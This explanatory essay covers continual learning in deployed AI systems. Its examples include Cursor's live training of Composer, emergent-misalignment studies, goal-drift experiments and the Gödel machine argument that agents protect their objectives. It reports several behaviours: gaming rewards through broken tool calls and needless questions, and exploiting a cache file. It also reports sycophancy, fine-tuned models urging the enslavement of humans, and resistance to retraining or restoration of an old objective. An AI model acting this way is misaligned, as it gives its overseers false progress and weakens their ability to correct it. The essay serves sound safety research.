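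The live loop starts when Cursor puts a version of Composer into the product. The software records how users respond, over billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and turns those responses into reward signals. The training algorithm uses these signals to adjust all the model's parameters. Staff then run the new version on a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, and release it if its results have not declined significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

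The speed also has a technical purpose. The usual training method estimates how a small change in the parameters would affect the score, and the estimate is accurate only if the data come from the current version of the model. Conversations collected before an update show how users responded to the previous version. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

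Live training can't replace simulation. A simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, while a real user's request usually produces only one. Bad attempts also annoy customers when they happen in the product, whereas in simulation they only waste some computing time. The model also has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad one long enough to give feedback. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation first, then refines it with live training.

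Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5. The test covered users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor pick the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the report gives no sample size or margin of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the two smaller figures are. The improvements also may not mean that the agent writes better code. Users might send fewer dissatisfied messages because the agent has become more agreeable, as GPT-4o did, and the share of edits that last can rise if the agent attempts only easy ones.

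### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score.

Suppose a valid attempt scores +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. On a task with a 20% chance of success, valid attempts average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call adds nothing to the score, which is better than −0.6. Training can favour broken calls without ever rewarding them, because each failed attempt makes valid calls less probable on similar tasks. The probabilities must add up to 1, so broken calls become more probable.

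Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an attempt is better than a broken call whenever it has any chance of success. The engineers changed the objective by giving a negative value to an outcome that used to have none, which didn't require a new algorithm.

The second fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing code, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. This was harder to separate from good behaviour than the first fault, since Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous. With the same scores as before, and a question worth 0, the agent gets the highest expected score by asking whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being right. If each question scores -0.3, that threshold falls to 35%.

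| Chance that an edit is right | Average score of editing | Best choice if questions are free | Best choice if a question costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | Ask | Ask |
| 40% | −0.2 | Ask | Edit |
| 60% | 0.2 | Edit | Edit |
| 80% | 0.6 | Edit | Edit |

Composer's actual reward favoured asking over editing more strongly than this. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

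This repair also changed the objective, and it required more judgement than the repair for broken calls, since nobody wants a deliberately broken tool call. Here, someone has to decide how many unnecessary questions are acceptable to prevent one bad edit, and the answer may differ between a beginner's practice project and a bank's payment system. A single penalty per question would apply the same trade-off to every user.

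### Whether real users expose such faults

Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking, also called specification gaming, a bigger risk but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, and there may be nothing outside the benchmark to reveal the cheating. Real users notice it because they are trying to get work done. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher score means a better model by definition.

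That condition failed in both of Composer's faults, where the reward omitted something users cared about. Training on users' reactions taught the model to ask too many questions. Staff found the problem because they were also tracking how often the agent made edits. If they had tracked only the reward, the change could have looked like progress.

The GPT-4o case is a more serious difficulty for the argument, because the users in the A/B test liked the faulty model. Most users can prefer a model that does more harm than good overall. Suppose 95 users out of 100 gain 1 unit each from a more agreeable model, and the other five lose 30 each after acting on bad encouragement. If people vote according to their own gain or loss, 95% prefer the new model, but total utility changes by 95 − 150 = −55. The vote would be even more favourable if the five didn't yet know what they had lost.

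Still, users' open feedback helped expose the fault in GPT-4o within about two days of the full release, after ratings in the test had failed to show it. Users' complaints also prompted the first goblin investigation. So Cursor has a point about real use, provided that somebody reads the complaints and compares them with the scores. Real use protects much less if users' reactions only go into the next round of training.

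Programming is also an easier case than conversation, because users notice straight away when code doesn't run, and a deleted edit is a fairly clear sign of failure. Someone told that a weak business plan is brilliant may not find out otherwise for a year. But code can also run well and contain a security hole. The user then keeps the edit, and Composer is rewarded for it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is too soon for such a fault to show.

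Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. The reward would then be closer to the result users care about, but it would be harder to tell which of an agent's many decisions deserved the credit.

### Later versions, and the change to Grok Build

Cursor also kept adjusting Composer's objective in simulation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. When new habits appeared during training, the engineers sometimes added another reward. At one point the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using all tools except the terminal.

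The report also gives the formula for a penalty on effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent uses, and k and q set the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, 3 units of effort cost 2, 8 units cost 4 and 15 units cost 6. The first 3 units cost as much as the last 7, so training presses the model to be quick on easy tasks and leaves it room to work on hard ones. This is a cost term of the kind that lifetime net utility requires, though it measures the agent's effort and leaves out other costs to the user.

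Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise way to correct a local mistake. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one bad call hardly affects the final score, so the engineers insert a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's probabilities for the next step. They then train the model to give similar probabilities without the hint at that step alone, while keeping the overall reward. Composer 2.5 also found new ways to cheat on artificial tasks. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools caught this, and no user was involved.

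In July 2026, Cursor removed the pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 from its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), and added one for Grok 4.5, a joint model with SpaceX's AI division. Cursor announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. In a help page from around that time, *Grok 4.6*, Cursor told users that Composer would remain available for fast, cheap everyday coding and that the new Grok model was for harder and longer work.

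Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that the company had rewritten the software but said the core experience, including the choice of models from other developers, was unchanged. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, adds that the product kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. If it does, the people who set its reward now work for a company with its own general-purpose models to promote, and users may not be able to tell whether that affects the model's weights.

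### The argument for never-ending learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. Developers usually train a system, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has declined. Behdin and colleagues think this wastes information if the world is too complex for the system to have found the best policy before release and the system still receives a score afterwards, such as an accepted suggestion or a completed taxi ride. They exempt systems that have nothing left to learn, such as a program that has already solved checkers.

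They give four reasons why learning before release is not enough. A system's own actions change its surroundings. Conditions also change for outside reasons, and situations arise that training did not cover. Finally, goals change when the people in charge adopt new priorities or have to follow new rules.

One of their examples is Cursor Tab, an autocomplete tool that Cursor trained on live use before it tried the method on Composer. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its objective is

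J(θ) = E[R(s, a)],

the average score R of a single suggestion a in a coding situation s, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Cursor could update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The live training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Users got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is a real benefit but a different one from what the 28% might suggest.

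The other commercial example is Lyft, a ride-hailing company that in 2021 began to update how it matches drivers with riders as results came in. It reported millions more rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Lyft ran extensive experiments before the worldwide release, and its researchers acknowledged that an algorithm that updates itself is hard to trust.

These results make a good case for learning after release when the score is sound, but they offer less guidance for when the goal changes. A system that learns continually can adapt quickly to a new reward function, but someone first has to notice that the old one is wrong and write a better one. In April 2025, ChatGPT met both of Behdin and colleagues' conditions, a complex world and plenty of ratings, but training on those ratings appears to have made it worse.

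Frequent updates also make testing harder. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, says that developers should ideally retest a system after every change, but that this is infeasible when each user's copy keeps changing separately. Cursor could retest Composer because everyone shared one model. Even then, small declines can each pass a test and add up to a large one. If engineers compared every version only with the one before and accepted any drop of up to 0.5%, four updates a day for 30 days could cut performance by 45% (0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.55). Comparing each version with a fixed earlier one would reveal the decline, as long as the tests measured the quality that was getting worse.

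## Language models retrained or redirected after alignment training

OpenAI and Cursor changed several things about their models at once while people were using them, so it is hard to tell which change caused which effect. Experiments allow cleaner comparisons. Researchers give a new objective to a model that has finished alignment training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and accept correction. They do this by training the model further or changing its instructions, then measure how much of the earlier behaviour remains.

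### Training on maths and code

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) retrained four small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used maths problems and, separately, programming problems, neither of which has any obvious connection with safety.

The study compared three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce written solutions. The second method added a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and a program scored them by checking the answer or running the code.

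The method with the penalty minimises

L + βD,

where L is the usual supervised loss, D measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over the possible next tokens, where P is the new model's probability for a token and Q is the original's. Suppose the original model would choose between two tokens 90% to 10%. If the new model chooses 80% to 20%, D is about 0.04. If it chooses 50% to 50%, D is about 0.51, so the penalty rises steeply as the model moves away.

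Elcock and colleagues then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, bias, sycophancy and willingness to accept shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning moved a measure by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure, and reinforcement learning changed three. Supervised fine-tuning affected safety and controllability most. Individual shifts ranged from −26 to +18 points, and about as many were beneficial as harmful, so a single overall score would have hidden most of the change.

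Much of the drift happened early in training. During maths training, one Qwen model had lost 7.39 points on instruction following by the first saved version and 11.83 by the last. In some runs, sycophancy changed early and then partly recovered, but the model was not simply returning to its original state, because its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) kept moving away from the original. Stopping training early is unlikely to prevent the drift, because much of it can happen by the time the model has learned its task.

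The penalty helped when it was strong enough. These figures come from a finer breakdown of the measures for two of the models:

| Penalty weight β | Average drift, in points | Results clearly changed, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

But the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point whether or not that point was good, so it also reduced some of the improvements.

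The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is safer in itself, because its runs also had a small drift penalty (β = 0.005) and a learning rate two to four times lower, so each update changed the model less. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and task only once. Their reward was unusually clear-cut because a maths answer is either right or wrong, whereas GPT-4o's training on user ratings had no such check.

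The results also do not show that the models acquired new goals. In the controllability tests, a model chooses between two written answers, for example about whether it would accept modification. Its choices may change because its aims have changed, or because training on maths has changed how it interprets such questions. The study also lists a lower rate of accepting modification as the better result, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of corrigibility as accepting correction. For that measure, the size of a shift is more informative than whether the study counts it as good or bad.

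Elcock and colleagues looked inside the models by measuring, for seven concepts, the distance between a model's average activations on opposite examples, such as power-seeking and neutral answers. The absolute correlations between changes in this distance and changes in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. This suggests that the drift affects the models' internal representations as well as their wording, but a model can represent power-seeking differently without having a stronger or weaker goal of gaining power.

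### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In reply to ordinary questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

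The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, compared with 0% for the original. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and apparently neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security course. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the intent implied by the training data matters more than the code. Later results complicate this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a GPT-4.1 model trained on the educational version did give misaligned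 answers when told that a task was for educational purposes. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than training on the plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%).

Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommends a crime in one answer and praises a dictator in the next has clearly changed, but it may not be pursuing a goal across the two answers. The agent that learned to go to the coin's old position, by contrast, consistently pursued the wrong goal.

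The most systematic results so far are from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items and removed any from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. This expresses the increase as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If a model deceives in 60% of tests at first and 77% afterwards, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43.

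Average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral also lost 6.67 points on tests of general capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. The Qwen result may mean only that the training had little effect. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-ons to the models, and the one for Qwen changed the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, in only 16 of 64 layers.

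A single misalignment rate can miss changes in other behaviours. Across the eight models, training on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions but raised discrimination by an average of 0.18 on the Δ scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs.

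### Why the effect spreads

One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and training on bad examples strengthens its representation of a bad one. Nadaf had the Qwen model process identical answers attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The model's activations differed between the two in a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. When Nadaf removed this speaker pattern from the activations throughout training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the speaker pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

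This is good evidence that the pattern can cause misaligned answers in that model. The evidence that training works through the pattern is weaker, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was nothing bad to generalise.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead instructed a model to act as an evil character, its harmfulness showed no such relationship with distance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,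 also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

Format also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted the direction in each model's activations that seemed to carry its misalignment. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, but the direction from an insecure-code model was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

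These results are evidence against the idea that training switches on a single evil persona everywhere. Training could still strengthen a persona mainly on prompts like the training data, which would fit most of both sets of findings. The unrelated directions that Li and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with Nadaf's shared pattern. However, Nadaf found that pattern in one model before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues extracted their directions from other models after fine-tuning.

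### Preserving alignment during further training

Adding good examples to the training data can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another test, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for a coding format.

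Adding the good examples afterwards has a similar weakness. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, in which the training data includes an instruction allowing the bad behaviour, such as permission to cheat on coding tasks. This too prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar instructions, even some with the opposite meaning, could later trigger it. The methods may still be worth using, since they often reduce misalignment even when the cues are present.

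Training on harmless data can also weaken alignment, as the maths and coding experiments found. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's safety training as well as its old skills. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) therefore looks for remedies among methods that help models remember how to do old tasks.

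Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, instead choose which examples to leave out. For each example, they calculate the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the model's parameters. The largest gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, where the aligned model would normally write more. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000, and then tried to make it comply with harmful requests.

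| Training examples | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% |
| Middle 20% by gradient size | 5.8% |
| Random 20% | 12.7% |
| Top 20% by gradient size | 18.4% |

In a separate comparison across three models, choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but it lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Both this method and the drift penalty limit how far the model moves from its old behaviour. This is useful when developers want to add a skill, but less so when they want to correct the old behaviour, because the examples that would change the model's behaviour most may then be the ones most needed for the correction.

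### New goals by instruction

Experiments with new instructions test whether an agent keeps to its current goal as other text accumulates in its context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, goals that favoured different stocks. The agents also received news and stakeholder messages that pushed them towards the opposite goal.

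Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T,

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in the other stocks, and T is the total budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. If it has 60% in the right stocks and leaves the rest unspent, it scores 0.2, so a score above zero does not always mean that the agent is working towards the other goal.

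Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 steps. The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted.

| Test | Followed the current goal consistently | Drifted or failed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | All except GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Takeover after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | The others, to varying degrees |
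| Takeover after GPT-4o-mini had run a simulation with a planned switch of goals at step 32 | GPT-5.1 | The others, to varying degrees |
| System prompt changed from profit to emissions after 15 steps | GPT and Gemini models, Claude with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude without reasoning |

The last test most closely resembles giving a deployed system a new objective. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt but left the agent's record of pursuing profit in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the change or had noticed it and kept the old goal anyway. Other researchers have found that some models act to preserve their current values when told they will be retrained, which is the kind of behaviour that the theory of the Gödel machine addresses.

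Much of the drift after takeovers looks more like poor execution than a new goal. After the longer planned switch, most agents correctly named the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. GPT-5-mini also drifted less when the prompt stated clearly that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. In a second simulation, where agents only had to rank emergency patients, most models recovered fully after a takeover. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task helped, though the simulations also differed in length and in the values involved. All these models now have successors, so their exact ranking matters less than the finding that how well a model resisted direct pressure did not predict how well it resisted inherited drift.

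An agent may also follow some instructions more reliably than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested three models on a series of 12 programming tasks, with an instruction that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments supporting the opposite value. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favour speed and the comments supported security, it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the two values were reversed. GPT-5 mini had resisted drift well in the investment fund setting, so an agent's resistance to drift in one setting is weak evidence about another.

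This asymmetry suggests that values from training affect which new instructions last. Anyone who could edit the code could exploit a model's leaning towards security by inventing a security concern. Grok Code Fast 1 also sometimes drifted away from caution, dropping an instruction to protect privacy when given comments that full user data would be more useful. Saebo and colleagues identified violations by searching the code for set patterns, which is reliable when the agent must choose between two options but cannot show why it chose one.

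*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes context compression as one cause of goal drift. The agent's software shortens earlier text to make room for more, and if the shortened version omits an instruction, the model no longer receives it.

### Learning on the job as a new training phase

Most of these experiments change a model once and then test it, but an agent that learns during deployment keeps changing. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that get one piece of feedback after each task and use it to update their stored context, parameters or both.

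Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) argue that continual learning amounts to a further training phase with its own objective, which is to do well at whatever job the agent has. Their post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, is part of their series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* and describes three ways the agent's values could change.

The first risk is uncontrolled generalisation. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, the system learns from the tasks it meets on the job, which nobody has selected with alignment in mind. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people who learn to exaggerate their hours because they bill by the hour, or who become more manipulative after years in sales. An agent's stored memories can have a similar effect without any change to its parameters. *Frontier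 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save highly rated episodes and later reuse them in situations that only look similar. For example, a support agent might learn from one grateful customer that refunds earn good ratings, and then offer them to everyone.

This route has the most evidence. Emergent misalignment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread in unexpected ways, and Composer learned from real use to avoid hard tasks. But the emergent misalignment experiments mostly used deliberately bad data, so they do not show how often ordinary work would cause such changes. *SEABench* (2026) addresses this more directly by looking for unsafe behaviour that arises when an agent updates itself through realistic use, without an attacker.

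The second route is reflection that simplifies values. An agent may come to see its values as special cases of one broader value, just as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian and decide that only welfare matters. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation. Some results could be good, such as concern for animals, but others could be terrible, such as a conclusion that killing everyone would end suffering.

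Subramani and colleagues respond to the objection that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. They argue that planning already requires an agent to question its subgoals, and that several things could extend this habit to its main goals. When being helpful conflicts with being honest, the agent may rank one above the other. It may meet situations for which people have no clear preferences, or change its mind about something its values depend on, such as what consciousness is. Developers may also encourage it to reflect. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection. A continual learner can save the conclusions it reaches, which a chatbot without memory would lose when the conversation ends.

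Subramani and colleagues argue, partly by analogy with human philosophers, that a system could become misaligned by reflecting on its goals. They offer no experimental evidence and acknowledge that several other researchers disagree about what would trigger this. A later post in the series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, lists this kind of misalignment among the open questions. The argument is plausible for agents that reason at length about their own aims, but it gives little idea of how often they would do so or what aims they would end up with.

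In the third route, values spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared parameter updates. If one copy saves a conclusion about what matters, the others may read and act on it. Values that favour influencing the future could spread most easily, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

The evidence for this route is indirect, because none of the following cases involved a lasting memory that many copies could read and edit. Some chatbot personas have spread by persuading users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, made misaligned by training on insecure code, wrote sequences of numbers. Training on these sequences could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations,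 such as 666. Menon and colleagues' takeovers also show that an agent can pick up another's drift from a shared record, though only within one simulation and with a record the researchers had supplied.

Subramani and colleagues think all three routes are more dangerous when updates are hard to read and can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. They suggest limiting how far updates can go, storing them as text where possible, and repeating some of the alignment training during deployment. A monitor can search text for worrying changes and remove them. Text could also make it easier for such changes to spread, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files could copy those files to a new agent without access to the model's parameters.

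## The Gödel machine: judging a new objective by the old one

The changes described so far came mostly from developers, users or the side effects of training. A system could also rewrite its own objective, and would then need a standard for judging the new one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that can rewrite almost any part of itself, including its objective, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more reward under its current objective. The design is theoretical, but any planner that evaluates its own future with its current objective would apply much the same standard, and so would have a reason to resist changes its developers want to make.

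### A proof before every rewrite

A Gödel machine has a single life of T steps, where T may be unknown. At any moment its utility function is typically

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where s is the machine's internal state, including its software, Env is the state of its surroundings, and r is the reward at each step. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. This is a lifetime sum like J, but it starts from the present step.

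The initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and could be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the software, the environment, the costs of computing and the utility function itself. It generates candidate programs together with proofs about them. Before the machine can run a candidate, it has to prove that

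u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off),

where t₁ is a moment shortly after the proof. Turning the switch on hands control to the new program, which may overwrite the old software, proof searcher included. Leaving it off lets the old program carry on.

Schmidhuber shows that this rule does not make the machine settle for the first small improvement. If the switch stays off, the search continues and may find something better, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of waiting. Suppose a rewrite available today would bring 300 units over the rest of the machine's life, while another week of searching would lead to one that brings a net 320. The inequality is then false for the first rewrite, so the machine keeps searching.

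The guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine with limited time also misses proofs that take too long to find. The theorem doesn't correct a badly chosen utility function either. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action for ever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher it would need to approve another change.

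### When the old objective approves a new one

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. In the recommender example, keeping behaviour A after day 40 would earn another 240 by the original measure, while switching to B, which the new term favours, would earn 180. A Gödel machine could not adopt the new term, even though B scores 300 under the new objective, because it would compare the two behaviours only by the original measure.

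*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions for the same reason. A later transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. The agent would then work against everything it used to value, so if it foresees this while it still loves books, it has a reason to prevent the change.

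Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function reads zero. Storing the function might use so many resources that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic: an agent may gain by visibly committing itself to retaliate. Suppose a rival would steal 30 units from the agent, and the agent would lose another 40 by retaliating. Retaliation after a theft would never be worthwhile under the agent's present objective, and the rival knows this. If the agent adds a term that makes retaliation certain, and this deters the rival 90% of the time, its expected loss falls from 30 to 0.1 × (30 + 40) = 7. Adding the term is therefore worthwhile under the old objective, even though carrying out the retaliation would not be.

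Threats can have a similar effect. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, suggests that criminal systems might accept law-abiding terms in their utilities to avoid incarceration. A Gödel machine could likewise approve an unwelcome edit if it could prove that it would otherwise be scrapped. Developers could not take its approval as a sign that it shared their aims, because it would also compare the edit with any chance of escape.

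### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next. Utility lies between 0 and 1 per step, with a discount factor γ. The agent's behaviour depends on how it evaluates the future:

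- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its current policy would continue whatever it did to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. To use invented numbers, suppose normal play earns 0.5 a step, play after the change would earn only 0.1 a step by the original utility function, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The discount weights add up to 10, so normal play is worth 5.

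| Agent | Value of leaving its utility alone | Value of setting it to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Leaves it alone |

The hedonistic agent expects the maximum score of 1 at every step. The realistic agent expects the change to leave its score at 0.5 for the current step but reduce it to 0.1 for each later step, giving a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The ignorant agent predicts that it will play the same chess whether or not it makes the change, so it might enter the command by accident.

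Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. Setting utility to 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. Afterwards it may care only about surviving to enjoy that utility, and so might resist anyone who tried to restore the old function. An ignorant agent risks damaging itself. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It needs no explicit penalty for self-modification. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to receive rewards for games it has not won, since that would change the input to its utility function and not the function itself.

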